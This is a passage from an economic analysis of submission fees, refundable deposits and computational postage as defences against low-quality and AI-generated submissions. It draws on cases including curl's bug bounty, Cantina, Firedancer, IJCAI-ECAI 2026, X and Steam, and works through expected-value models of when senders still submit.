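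Limits per person would also delay useful automated work that arrives in bulk. At two submissions a month, a single credential holder would have needed 23 months to submit the 45 findings that curl received in one batch from Anthropic in November. Porcelli would give such senders a separate route, in which a program signs its requests with a key that identifies its operator. curl could then accept large batches from a company it can identify and limit anonymous senders to two submissions a month.

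## How does a fee or a refundable deposit deter submissions?

A submission fee deters bad submissions if it makes them lose money on average. The platform doesn't need to know who the sender is or whether the sender is a person. A refundable deposit works in much the same way, except that most people get their money back.

### Postage for email

Much of the theory comes from work on junk email, which cost almost nothing to send but took up the recipient's time. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993) proposed requiring computing time from senders instead of money, so that a note to a friend wouldn't cost as much as a postage stamp. The sender's computer might work on a calculation for ten seconds, and the recipient's would check the answer in a hundredth of a second.

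When senders must do a calculation for each message, the thousandth has to take as long as the first, or bulk mailers would do less work per message. One calculation Dwork and Naor proposed is finding a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number. If the prime has 1,024 binary digits, finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications and checking it takes one. The number whose root is needed depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so senders can't reuse an answer.

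*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler scheme, which Back proposed in 1997 without knowing about the earlier one. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address with a random number and scrambles the result with a standard function, trying new numbers until the output begins with enough binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient can check the resulting stamp in one attempt, and keeps a list of used stamps so that nobody can reuse one.

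Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long a computer would have to work on each email to make spamming unattractive. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that advertisers might pay up to 0.1 cents per message. At those prices, each computer would have to be limited to 2,000 messages a day, or 43 seconds of work per message. Spammers also use hijacked computers, which cost them almost nothing. If they controlled a million of these, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would take 346 seconds of work per message.

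The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, but some sent far more. Laurie and Clayton checked the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The 43-second stamp would have delayed 5% of them during their busy hours, and the 346-second stamp 13%. They had hoped for a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders needed and what spammers could sustain, but found a factor of four to eight.

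The gap between honest users and spammers is wider on open platforms, because few honest people submit 60 stories a day. *ClawXiv* (2026) proposes an archive for papers that people write with AI, where newcomers with nobody to vouch for them would do about an hour of computing per paper. That is trivial after months of research, but it's also cheap for spammers. At Laurie and Clayton's $1 a day for a computer, an hour costs about 4 cents, so stamps for 500 papers would cost $21. A stamp that cost the sender $10 would keep a computer busy for ten days.

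Real money doesn't have this problem, but a flat charge on all email would have been very expensive. In the slides for their talk, Laurie and Clayton put the total for a one-cent stamp at $91 billion a year.

### Bonds that the reader can keep

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, suggested returning the money to senders whose messages were welcome. Under their "attention bond", a stranger puts up a sum that the recipient has chosen in advance, and the recipient decides whether to keep it after reading the message. A sender who puts up *D* and loses it with probability *q* expects to lose *qD*. The recipient can keep the bond more often from people who waste her time, so they expect to lose more on the same bond. Senders know what their messages contain before anyone reads them, so the bond gives them a reason to hold back messages the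 recipient is unlikely to welcome.

Loder and colleagues also worked out how large the bond should be. In their simplest model the recipient always keeps the bond, so it is a fee. The best amount for sender and recipient together is then the recipient's average loss per message, which is the cost of reading the message minus what it is worth to her.

Suppose that reviewing a report for the curl project takes six hours at $50 an hour, or $300, and that a confirmed flaw is worth $5,000 to the project. If 15% of reports are valid, the average report is worth $750 and the formula gives a negative fee, meaning the project should pay people to send reports, as a bug bounty does. If 5% are valid, the average report is worth $250 and the best fee is $50.

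A recipient who considers only her own interests will charge more than the socially best fee. Her best amount is half the sum of her average loss and the most that any sender stands to gain. If senders gain up to $1,150, she would charge $600, twelve times the socially best fee. These figures are rough, partly because the model assumes that a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the recipient, which isn't true of bug reports. But they show why it matters who sets the amount and who keeps the money.

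Attention bonds never became a normal part of email. In *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008), John Levine warned that swindlers would lure people into writing to them and keep the bonds. He also estimated that if one email in a hundred needed a bond, the system would have to process about a thousand times as many payments as PayPal did. In *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008), Lim added that hijacked computers might make the scheme unworkable. A program running on someone else's computer could presumably post bonds with that person's money.

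Processing payments is less of a problem for a single platform. Clarkesworld gets about 1,200 stories a month, which any card processor can handle. However, swindlers could still set up fake magazines to collect fees.

### How high a fee has to be

Suppose a submission costs *c* to produce, earns a reward *V* with probability *p*, and carries a fee *f*. Someone who cares only about money will submit it when

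*pV* − *c* ≥ *f*

If a researcher spends 20 hours on a report and values her time at $30 an hour, *c* is $600. At curl's average reward of about $1,150, she needs a 52% chance of success for the work to pay, even without a fee. A chatbot brings *c* close to zero, so without a fee almost any chance of a reward is worth taking.

If *c* is zero and the reward is $1,150, a $10 fee deters only senders who put their chance of success below about 0.9%, and a $100 fee those who put it below about 8.7%. But rewards depended on severity. daniel.haxx.se put them at roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. The lowest chance of success at which a report still pays is therefore:

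| Fee | Low severity, $500 | Average reward, $1,150 | Medium severity, $2,500 | High severity, $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| $100 | 20% | 8.7% | 4% | 2% |

In 2025 just under 5% of curl's reports were valid, so the average report was worth at most about $57 to its sender. A $10 fee would have reduced that to at most about $47, and a $100 fee would have made the sender lose at least about $43 per report on average.

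The same $100 fee would have been hard on the better researchers of earlier years. Up to October 2024, 15.4% of reports were confirmed, so researchers as a group would have paid about $650 in fees for every confirmed flaw, more than half of the average reward of $1,220 at the time.

Whether a fee deters a sender depends on his own estimate of *p*, the chance that his report is valid, and that estimate may be far too high. Someone whose chatbot has convinced him that he has, say, a 50% chance of having found a real vulnerability in curl has an expected reward of $575 and will pay $100 to submit it. He may learn from losing the money. But the fee does little to deter his first report, and a platform with a steady supply of newcomers receives many first reports.

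Honest writers also have poor odds of selling a story to a magazine. Even if Clarkesworld had bought every story that reached a second reading in 2025, the average 5,000-word submission would have earned its author about $7, so a $10 fee would exceed the expected payment. Many writers would submit anyway because they want to be published, but so would some senders of machine-written stories, since the fee is the same whether or not they wrote the story.

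*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), a position paper about machine-learning conferences, similarly objects that a fee that is too low deters nobody, while one that is too high excludes researchers without strong institutional support.

### Refundable deposits

A refundable deposit can be larger than a fee because honest senders usually get it back. Cantina, a platform that hosts bug bounties, lets each bounty require a deposit, and its examples use $10 and $100. Under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, researchers add money to an account balance through the payment company Stripe. Cantina previously accepted only USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, sent over the Ethereum network.

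Cantina refunds the deposit for valid reports and for legitimate reports that are invalid, for example because the flaw is outside the bounty's scope. Researchers forfeit the deposit for spam, for low-effort or AI-generated reports, and for exaggerating a flaw's severity. Cantina may also take action against the accounts of repeat abusers.

If *D* is the deposit, *q* the chance that the platform judges the submission abusive, and *l* the cost of having the money tied up, a sender submits when

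*pV* − *c* ≥ *qD* + *l*

Suppose the deposit is $100 and a review takes 30 days. At an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up the money costs about 80 cents. Suppose also that the platform catches a spammer 80% of the time and wrongly penalizes an honest reporter 3% of the time. The spammer then expects to lose $80.80 per report and the honest reporter $3.80. With curl's average reward, the two compare as follows:

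| Charge | Expected cost to spammer | Expected cost to honest reporter | Chance of success the spammer needs | Chance of success the honest reporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 fee | $10 | $10 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| $100 fee | $100 | $100 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| $100 deposit | $80.80 | $3.80 | 7.0% | 0.3% |

The deposit deters this spammer almost as well as a $100 fee and costs the honest reporter less than a $10 one.

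This result assumes that the platform catches 80% of spam reports and wrongly keeps the deposit on 3% of honest ones. If AI-written reports became more convincing and the platform caught only 20% of them, the spammer's expected forfeit would fall from $80 to $20. The platform could bring it back to $80 by raising the deposit from $100 to $400, but the honest reporter would then expect to forfeit $12 and would have $400 tied up in each report. Raising the deposit increases both expected forfeits in proportion, so a deposit does little for a platform that can't tell good senders from bad ones.

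Lost interest understates the burden of a deposit on people with little money, because the deposit also limits how many reports they can have open. If a researcher can spare $500 and reviews take a month, a $100 deposit limits her to five open reports at a time, or 60 a year. A spammer with $50,000 can have 500 open at a time.

Platforms also have to hold a separate deposit for each open report. If a single $100 balance could cover 20 reports at once, a spammer could lose at most $5 per report. Cantina describes its requirement as a minimum balance, while *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes it as a stake on each submission.

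### Who decides, and who keeps the money

A platform can collect a fee without judging the report, but before refunding or keeping a deposit, reviewers have to decide whether an invalid report was abusive or just mistaken, often after spending hours finding out that it was invalid. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bug bounties reject reports, describes reviewing as largely manual and calls for more consistent judgments. If two reviewers would treat the same report differently, an honest researcher can't know whether a mistake would lose her the deposit.

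curl's figures show how hard it is to draw this line. Only about a fifth of its reports in early 2025 were obvious slop, and most of the others were wrong too. Keeping deposits only for obvious slop would therefore have barely raised the confirmed rate. Keeping them for more of the remaining reports would have deterred more people, but some of those people had made honest mistakes.

Cantina's rules don't always settle whether a deposit is refunded or forfeited. A valid report written by an AI agent qualifies for a refund, but it also qualifies for forfeiture because it is AI-generated. This could matter a lot to researchers, now that AI tools find many genuine flaws. The earlier rules penalized researchers who intentionally exaggerated a flaw's severity, but the current table lists any "over-inflated" severity claim and doesn't mention intent. A researcher who finds a real flaw and honestly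 overrates it could lose her deposit.

According to Oyama and colleagues, Cantina keeps forfeited deposits. Such a rule gives a platform a reason to judge reports harshly. On 1,000 honest reports with $100 deposits, a platform that wrongly penalized 10% instead of 3% would collect an extra $7,000. It would also risk its reputation and could lose researchers to a competitor, which Loder and colleagues give as reasons why a recipient might return bonds. These restraints are probably weaker at a platform that already gets more reports than it can read, since it may even benefit from losing some researchers.

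Loder and colleagues suggest paying forfeited bonds to other participants, so that the person who judges a message gains nothing by calling it spam. A platform could also give the money to charity or, if the bond is in cryptocurrency, destroy it, which is known as burning.

All of these options leave the reviewers unpaid. Curl's team spends 1.5 to 12 hours on a report, so a forfeited $100 deposit would pay them between $8 and $67 an hour. It might be fairest for one group to decide whether a report is abusive and for the money to go to a different group that reviewed it, but small projects rarely have enough people for that.

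### Researchers who give up

Oyama and colleagues modeled a bug bounty that becomes harder to use because of deposits, identity checks or demands for proof. In the model, researchers and criminals race to find the same severe flaws. Criminals never submit anything to the platform, so the extra burden falls only on researchers, and some of them leave. The company then reviews fewer reports and pays fewer bounties, but criminals find more of the flaws first.

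In the main example, raising the burden by about a third cuts the number of expert researchers from 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%. As reviewing becomes more expensive, the company saves more by receiving fewer reports, and above a certain review cost the barrier reduces its total costs. That threshold is generally higher for companies that would lose more from an attack.

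These results apply to a company that leaves its rewards unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts its rewards never gains from the barrier, because it could discourage researchers more cheaply by paying them less.

The model includes no worthless reports, although deterring them is the main reason for deposits. A deposit that deterred mostly spammers would do better than the model predicts. The model's parameters are also illustrative, and it probably overstates the damage if criminals and researchers mostly find different flaws.

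Still, the model provides a useful test. A barrier has certainly helped if it saves more in reviewing and bounties than the cost of one successful attack multiplied by the number of valid severe reports it drives away. If an attack would cost a company $500,000, a barrier that drives away one such report a year must save more than $500,000 a year to pass. The test is deliberately strict. Criminals wouldn't exploit every flaw that researchers failed to report, so a barrier that fails may still be worthwhile.

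### Yearly fees and profitable spam

A yearly fee is easier to collect than a fee per submission, but it does little to limit volume because every submission after the payment is free. At $50 a year, an author who submits one story pays $50 for it, while someone who submits 200 pays 25 cents per story.

A yearly fee helps enforce bans, because a banned sender has to pay again to come back. If a platform bans people after ten bad reports, a $50 membership costs them $5 per report. With a reward of $1,150, they would break even if about 0.4% of their reports succeeded.

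In *Flow-by-Flow*, which is about overloaded reviewers at institutions such as patent offices and journals, Naito (2026) argues that each submission must require its own payment or credential. Otherwise, a program can produce further submissions for almost nothing. But senders may respond to a price per item by putting more into each item. Naito notes that the European Patent Office also charges for every claim beyond the fifteenth and every page beyond the thirty-fifth. A bug bounty with a $100 fee might need a similar rule to stop people from packing ten doubtful flaws into one report.

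Even a fee on every submission doesn't deter senders who expect to earn more than they pay. If someone sends 1,000 machine-written reports, at a fee of $100 each, to a bounty that pays $2,500 for a medium-severity flaw, and 5% are valid, he pays $100,000, earns $125,000 and keeps $25,000. At 1.5 to 12 hours per report, the reviewers still work 1,500 to 12,000 hours, the same as without a fee. The fee would be worthwhile only if the money went to the reviewers.

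In the 2006 BU Today interview *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks*, Van Alstyne, one of the economists who proposed the attention bond, discussed plans by Yahoo and AOL to charge bulk mailers for direct access to inboxes. He was fairly sure the charge would reduce fraud, but he expected it to increase unsolicited advertising, because companies that could afford it would get their messages marked as legitimate.

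Naito objects to money for a related reason. Some people are thousands of times richer than others, so a fee that a large company would notice would exclude many individuals. Everyone has the same number of hours in a day, so he considers making senders wait at an office that checks their identity, once for each submission. He offers this mainly to show that such a rule is possible and doesn't recommend it as it stands. Rich senders could pay others to wait for them. Like a fee, a wait also doesn't deter submissions that are valuable enough to their senders. In one of his examples, a submission is worth as much to its sender as 333 hours of waiting.

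### Agents that can pay

AI agents can now make payments for their owners. A $100 fee still costs the owner $100, so an agent that can pay doesn't defeat the fee the way an agent that can solve a captcha defeats the captcha. But it does remove the nuisance of paying, which may be much of what makes small fees work. If filling in a payment form takes two minutes and the sender values his time at $15 an hour, the form takes 50 cents' worth of his time. A 50-cent fee would therefore cost him a dollar in total if he paid it himself, and 50 cents if an agent did.

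An agent can also estimate each submission's chance of success, look up the reward and pay only if the expected return exceeds the fee. Good estimates would spare reviewers many bad submissions, but an agent that greatly overestimated its chances could spend a $1,000 budget on 100 worthless reports at $10 each before its owner noticed.

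## What happened when platforms began to charge?

Few platforms that charge have published figures showing what the charge did. Most also changed something else at the same time, such as their rewards, so even a clear fall in submissions would have several possible causes. Five well-known charges are:

| Platform | Charge | What happens to the money | Figures published since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firedancer (bug reports) | 1 SOL, about $100, per report | The reporter destroys it | None |
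| Ethereum (bug reports) | A "small" amount per report | The reporter destroys it | None |
| IJCAI-ECAI 2026 (AI papers) | $100 per paper, with a waiver | It pays for reviewers' benefits | Total submissions |
| X (new accounts in two countries) | $1 a year | X keeps it | None |
| Steam (computer games) | $100 per game | The developer recovers it after $1,000 of sales | Games released per year |

### Burning money to report a bug

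Firedancer is software for the computers that process transactions on the Solana cryptocurrency network. A serious flaw could interrupt payments or leave those computers with conflicting records of people's balances. From 9 April to 9 May 2026, its developer, Jump Crypto, ran a $1 million contest for outsiders to find flaws in the code. According to 吳 (2026), in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*, 162 researchers sent 809 reports, which contained 127 distinct security issues. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, and the backlog peaked at 299.

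These figures imply that just under 250 reports were valid, or about 30%, roughly twice curl's confirmed rate up to 2024. Jump Crypto's engineers were therefore receiving a fairly high share of valid reports, but about 26 reports arrived each day. At curl's 1.5 to 12 hours per report, reviewing all 809 would have taken 1,200 to 9,700 hours.

In October Jump Crypto began requiring reporters to burn 1 SOL per report. They lose it even if the flaw is real but someone else reported it first. Jump Crypto said that AI-generated junk had taken up so much of its engineers' time that it delayed fixes for important bugs. Ishan Bhatt, one of its researchers, said that AI had made bugs easy to find but that interpreting them still took a lot of work. The new form also limits reports to 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words, which engineers can read in two or three minutes, although they still have to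 test the claim.

Under earlier rules on Immunefi, a platform that hosts bounties for cryptocurrency projects, Firedancer's team had to treat a report as valid and eligible for a reward unless it could show clear evidence that it already knew about the flaw. Now reporters pay for duplicates, although they usually can't see which flaws the team knows about. Researchers who run the same AI tools over the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. If half of all valid reports are duplicates, someone who sends only valid reports loses $200 on average for each one that counts as new.

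The $100 fee probably wouldn't have stopped most of the contest's reports. If Jump Crypto paid out the full $1 million, a valid report earned about $4,000 on average, so the fee would have deterred only people who thought their report had less than a 2.5% chance of being valid. The 162 researchers would have lost about $81,000 in fees between them, compared with the $1 million they shared in rewards.

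Jump Crypto also doubled its standard rewards until 20 November. It tripled them for flaws in Alpenglow, Solana's new voting system, with up to $300,000 for a critical one. Raising rewards while charging a fee should attract strong reports and discourage weak ones. A report with probability *p* of earning a standard reward *R* was worth *pR* on average before the change and 2*pR* − $100 during the promotion. It therefore became more attractive if *pR* was above $100 and less attractive if it was below. For a $5,000 reward, that threshold is a 2% chance of success.

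Jump Crypto has published no report counts since the change. The length limit and higher rewards began at the same time as the fee, so a November count couldn't isolate the fee's effect. Counts after 20 November would be more useful if the fee stays in place, because the doubled rewards have ended.

The dollar cost of the burn also varies with the exchange rate. One SOL traded above $200 at times in 2025, so the same rule would then have cost reporters twice as much.

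The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, also requires a burn. Its form gives the reporter the details of a time-limited transaction that destroys a stated amount of ether, the network's currency. Completing the transaction unlocks the rest of the form. The foundation discards reports that are out of scope or lack a working demonstration of the flaw, without a refund or a reply. It aims to answer other reports within seven working days.

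In its guidance for AI agents, the Ethereum Foundation describes the burn as a small one meant to deter spam. The guidance doesn't give the amount, the starting date or any effect on the number of reports. In its bounty rules, last updated on 20 May 2026, the foundation warns of slower replies because of AI submissions but doesn't mention a burn, so it may have begun later.

The foundation pays up to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw and up to $1 million for a critical one. If the burn were $20, a 1% chance of earning $2,000 would be enough to cover it.

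A burn that is too small to deter this sender could still persuade him to test his findings before he sends them. Suppose a test costs him *k* dollars and always gives the right answer. With a burn of *f* and a reward of *V*, he expects to make *pV* − *f* if he sends an untested finding. If he tests first and sends only real flaws, he expects *p*(*V* − *f*) − *k*. Testing first is better when

*k* < (1 − *p*)*f*

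The reward doesn't appear in this condition because he receives it for a real flaw whether or not he tests. With a $20 burn and a 1% chance that the finding is real, he should test it if the test costs less than $19.80. With no burn, testing never saves him money.

The foundation has made testing easier with guidance for agents that lists the checks in order, up to reproducing the flaw on a private copy of the network. This wouldn't work nearly as well for a magazine, because writers have no comparable way to test whether an editor will buy a story.

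Burns leave a public record on the blockchain, so an outsider who could identify the foundation's burn transactions could count them month by month, even if the foundation never published a total. The record also weakens reporters' anonymity, since many people buy cryptocurrency through exchanges that check identities.

The foundation accepts anonymous reports but pays only people who prove who they are, and it can't pay anyone in a sanctioned country such as Iran. Anonymous reporters and people in sanctioned countries therefore spend money on reports but can't collect a reward, although the foundation can donate an anonymous reporter's reward to charity.

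### A conference that charged for the second paper

Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of 500 economics journals charged submission fees. Large AI conferences rarely do, but IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a joint international and European conference, charged $100 per paper. According to IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), the growing number of submissions had overstretched reviewers, who took less part in discussions and wrote fewer constructive reviews. The organizers wanted to encourage quality over quantity.

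The organizers waived the fee for any paper whose authors had no other paper under submission to the conference. Submitting a second paper also removed the waiver from the first, so someone working alone paid nothing for one paper, $200 for two and $300 for three.

The fee depended on a paper's co-authors. If a professor's name was on five papers, each with a different student who had no other submission, the fee applied to all five, but it would have applied to none if she had taken her name off them. This gave research groups a reason to leave out people who deserved credit, or to credit them on only one paper. Under IJCAI's *Important Dates*, however, groups could not change the author list after submission.

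The fees went to reviewers. IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* offered free conference registration to those who did everything on time and took on extra papers, half off to reliable reviewers who did less, and a quarter off to people who helped with a few reviews. Unused money carries over to the next year. Each paper received at least two reviews, so the fee came to at most $50 per review. This is much less than the work costs, but conferences normally don't pay reviewers at all.

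IJCAI (2026) counted 6,342 submissions, of which it accepted 858. MyHuiban's *Conference Information* gives the counts for earlier years:

| Year | Fee | Submissions | Change from previous year | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | 4,566 | | 14.1% |
| 2024 | None | 5,651 | +24% | 14.0% |
| 2025 | None | 5,404 | −4% | 19.3% |
| 2026 | $100, with waiver | 6,342 | +17% | 13.5% |

Submissions rose in the year of the fee, but the counts may not be comparable. The 2026 total includes the journal and demonstration tracks, which had no fee, and MyHuiban doesn't specify which tracks its figures cover. The 2026 conference was also held jointly with ECAI, which probably attracted some authors who would otherwise have submitted to ECAI alone.

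Submissions to IJCAI might have risen faster without the fee. At NeurIPS, a larger machine-learning conference, they rose 42% in a year, from 21,575 to 30,709, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). If IJCAI had grown at that rate, it would have received about 7,700 papers in 2026, or 1,350 more than it did.

But IJCAI was already growing more slowly than NeurIPS. Its submissions rose about 9% a year from 2023 to 2025, while NeurIPS submissions rose about 24% a year from 2021 to 2025. Growth then roughly doubled at both conferences, to 17% at IJCAI and 42% at NeurIPS. This comparison gives no sign that the fee slowed IJCAI's growth, although two conferences with different deadlines are weak evidence.

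At the opening ceremony, program chair Diego Calvanese credited the quality of reviewing partly to the fee policy and partly to a limit of eight submissions per person. The organizers had promised to assess the initiative carefully but have not published an assessment beyond his remark.

IJCAI has the data for a good test of its submission fee. It required every author to have an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers, so it can count the papers each person submitted. If the fee worked as intended, the number of authors with two or three papers should have grown much more slowly than the number with one. The limit of eight papers would hardly affect this comparison. IJCAI could also count the papers that authors abandoned between the submission deadline on 19 January and the payment deadline a week later, but that would miss people who heard about the fee in November and never wrote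 a second paper.

Zachariah (2025), in *The Price of Peer Review?*, objected that the fee didn't address why researchers write so many papers. Universities often judge them by how many papers they publish at top conferences, and $100 is little compared with what an extra publication can do for a career. He also thought conferences should reduce the differences between authors instead of widening them, and valued the feedback reviewers gave him as a student. The waiver partly addresses this, since a student with one paper pays nothing, but it doesn't help a student whose supervisor has also submitted another paper.

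### X's dollar a year

In October 2023 the social network X, formerly Twitter, began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines, but not existing ones, $1 a year under a program called Not A Bot. New users also had to verify a phone number. Those who didn't pay could read posts, watch videos and follow accounts, but they couldn't post, reply or like anything. X said it wanted to reduce spam and automated accounts and wasn't doing this for profit.

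At the prices University of Cambridge researchers found for fake phone verifications, the $1 fee would make a fake account about five times as expensive with an American number (26 cents) and more than 13 times as expensive with a Russian one (8 cents).

Someone who posted 50 times a day for a year would still pay only about 0.005 cents per post. A spammer who earned 0.05 cents per link would recover the $1 fee after 2,000 links, or 40 days at 50 posts a day. The fee could therefore stop such a spammer only if X usually banned his accounts sooner. He could also try to open accounts in a country where X didn't charge.

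Needing a way to pay may have been a bigger obstacle than the amount, because most online payments require a bank card or something similar. A platform can refuse a card already used on a banned account, and a spammer who needs 1,000 accounts may find 1,000 cards harder to get than $1,000. The requirement can also keep out honest people who don't have a card.

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that a small fee for new users was unfortunately the only way to curb bots, and that new users would be able to post for free after three months. That exception would have greatly weakened the fee, because a spammer could open thousands of accounts, wait three months and then post without paying.

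X doesn't appear to have extended the charge to all new users worldwide, and it has published no figures on how the trial affected spam or sign-ups. It could have compared the two trial countries with similar countries where it charged nothing, counting how many people signed up and how many of them it later banned for spam. Comparing any falls in the two numbers would have shown whether the charge mostly kept out spammers or ordinary users.

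### Steam's returnable $100

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has charged developers a fee since 2012. That year its owner, Valve, introduced Greenlight, in which players voted on which games Steam should sell. Developers paid $100 once and could then submit as many games as they liked. In June 2017 Valve replaced the vote with Steam Direct, which charges $100 for each game. A new developer also has to complete identity and tax paperwork and wait 30 days after paying before releasing a first game.

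Valve described the fee as a way to reduce noise among submissions. It considered charging up to $5,000 but chose $100 after developers objected that a high fee would exclude small studios.

Valve returns the fee once a game has earned $1,000, so the charge falls mainly on games that hardly anyone buys. A developer selling a game at $5 needs 200 sales to get the money back. Steam's refunds depend on customers' purchases rather than on reviewers' decisions, as Cantina's do, so Valve has no disputed judgments to make and gains little by withholding refunds. A magazine could similarly refund its fee for every accepted story, but Clarkesworld accepts so few that almost every honest writer would lose the money.

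Steam's $100 fee per game hasn't kept the number of new games down. Outside trackers counted fewer than 5,000 in 2016 and more than 18,000 in 2024. The increase doesn't show that the fee failed, because Valve removed the players' vote when it introduced the fee, and the vote had probably kept out many more games. Tools for making games also became cheaper and easier to use during those years.

Still, a platform can charge $100 per submission and see its volume more than triple. Most commercial games take months to make, so the fee is a small part of their cost. If a developer spends 500 hours on a game and values her time at $20 an hour, the fee adds 1% to the $10,000 of work she has put in. For someone who can assemble a poor game in an afternoon, the fee might be most of the cost.

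Even so, some developers profited from worthless games through Steam's trading cards, which players earn by playing and can sell. These developers gave copies of their games to thousands of automated accounts and sold the cards those accounts collected. In May 2017, Valve began withholding cards until a game showed signs of having real players. This removed the reward for making fake games, and it probably worked better against that scheme than any fee small studios could afford.

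Steam can also tolerate more bad submissions than a magazine or a bug bounty. Valve does only a basic check that each game works and contains nothing harmful, and leaves the rest to customers' reviews and automatic recommendations. A bad game that nobody sees takes little of anyone's time, whereas a bad security report may take an engineer a day.

### What the price of a domain name does to phishing

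The best evidence that price affects abuse comes from INFERMAL, a study of malicious domain names by Nosyk and colleagues. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, funded it. INFERMAL found 49% more malicious registrations for each dollar off the price, and 88% more where the seller included free services such as web hosting. Criminals seem to respond to the total cost of setting up a fake website, including hosting as well as the name.

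Phishers probably respond so strongly to price because domain names are nearly interchangeable and each is useful only until somebody blocks it. They may need hundreds, so a difference of a dollar per name adds up. For a $5 name, a 10% price increase, or 50 cents, would be associated with about 18% fewer malicious registrations.

The estimate doesn't show what would happen if every seller raised its prices, because some of the difference probably comes from spammers moving elsewhere, as they did when they switched from Chinese domain names to Russian ones. The 49% figure may be a reasonable guide for one platform that wants fewer bad submissions, but it probably overstates what a fee would achieve if all platforms charged it.

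Price may also be a proxy for other differences between sellers. Those that compete on price may spend less on dealing with complaints, or may welcome customers who buy in bulk. The study accounted for how sellers respond to abuse, but a statistical comparison can't correct for differences that nobody measured. A better test would have sellers change only their prices, at randomly chosen times, and record what happened to malicious registrations.

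The result also can't be applied to much larger fees. The estimate is plausible for products that mostly cost a few dollars, but at $100 it would imply that the fee cuts abuse by an implausible factor of about 200 million billion. Phishing names are also worth much less each than security reports, so each dollar matters far more to someone who needs hundreds of disposable names than to someone hoping for one $5,000 bounty.

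The 49% figure covers only malicious registrations, so it doesn't show how many honest customers a higher price would drive away. A dollar or two probably matters little to a business that plans to keep its name for years, but it may matter more to someone registering a name for a hobby. A platform considering a fee would need to know how many of its submitters are in that position.

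## Does a fee raise the quality of what is submitted?

A fee can shorten a review queue without improving the quality of the submissions in it. If it deters valid and invalid submissions in equal proportion, reviewers have fewer to read, but finding each valid one takes as long as before. The share of submissions confirmed as valid rises only if the fee deters a larger share of the invalid ones than of the valid ones.

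Suppose a project like curl receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and each takes six hours to review. A fee could do any of the following:

| Effect of the fee | Valid reports left | Confirmed rate | Review hours | Hours per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 50 | 5% | 6,000 | 120 |
| Deters half of all reports | 25 | 5% | 3,000 | 120 |
| Deters 80% of invalid, 10% of valid | 45 | 19% | 1,410 | 31 |
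| Deters 50% of invalid, 80% of valid | 10 | 2% | 2,910 | 291 |

Hardly any platforms have published the share of submissions they confirmed as valid before and after they began to charge, so the best evidence comes from academic journals, courts and government offices.

### Who pays and who gives up

Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, models an author who can either try a journal or send her paper straight to the next one down the ranking. She tries the journal when

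*e*<sup>−*ρd*</sup>[*C* + *p*(*V* − *C*)] − *C* − *wd* ≥ *f*

Here *V* is what publication in this journal is worth to her, *C* is what the paper is worth if she moves on to the next journal, and *p* is her estimate of the chance of acceptance. The journal takes time *d* to decide, she discounts the future at rate *ρ*, and waiting costs her *w* per period. The fee is *f*. If the journal decided at once, the left side would be *p*(*V* − *C*).

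Slow decisions also deter submissions. Suppose publication in a journal is worth $10,000 to an author, publication in the next journal is worth $4,000, and she puts her chance of acceptance at the first at 20%. With an immediate decision, trying the first journal is worth $1,200 more to her than going straight to the next. If the decision takes a year and she discounts the future at 5% a year, the gain falls to about $950, so a slow journal can deter her with a fee about $250 lower.

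A fee keeps the authors who value submitting most, and they don't necessarily have the best papers. A professor with a permanent job may have a 30% chance of acceptance but only $1,000 to gain, so submitting is worth $300 to her. A researcher whose contract is running out may have a 5% chance and $20,000 to gain, so submitting is worth $1,000 to him. A $500 fee would deter the professor, who has the stronger paper, but not the researcher. A fee improves quality only if authors who value submitting more also have better papers on average.

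A fee can easily fail to raise the quality of bug bounty reports, because the people with the most reliable reports may not be the most willing to pay. Someone who finds a flaw in curl at work and reports it as a favor may be 90% sure it is real but have almost nothing to gain. A $20 fee could stop her from submitting it, while someone with a 2% chance of a $5,000 reward would pay.

### Fees at economics journals

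Fourie's census covers the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept papers from outsiders. In July 2026, 113 of them charged for each submission, with a median fee of $143. Among the top fifty journals, 68% charged, compared with 2% of the bottom fifty. Of the journals counted as free, 337 were classified that way only because an automated search found no fee.

Fees have been rising. Of 66 journals that also appear in a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fee and one had lowered it. Two of the best-known finance journals charge far more than the median. According to *The Revenue of Finance Journals* (2025), the Journal of Financial Economics raised its fee from $750 to $850 in 2023, and the Journal of Finance raised its fee from $250 to $462 in 2022.

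Journals charge submission fees mostly where acceptance is worth a lot. An author may pay $850 for a chance at a publication that could make her career, but few would pay that at the journal ranked 480th. This doesn't show that fees improved the top journals' submissions, because those journals would attract strong papers anyway. Whether a journal charges also depends on its publisher, since 34% of Elsevier's journals in the census charge and only 3% of Springer Nature's do.

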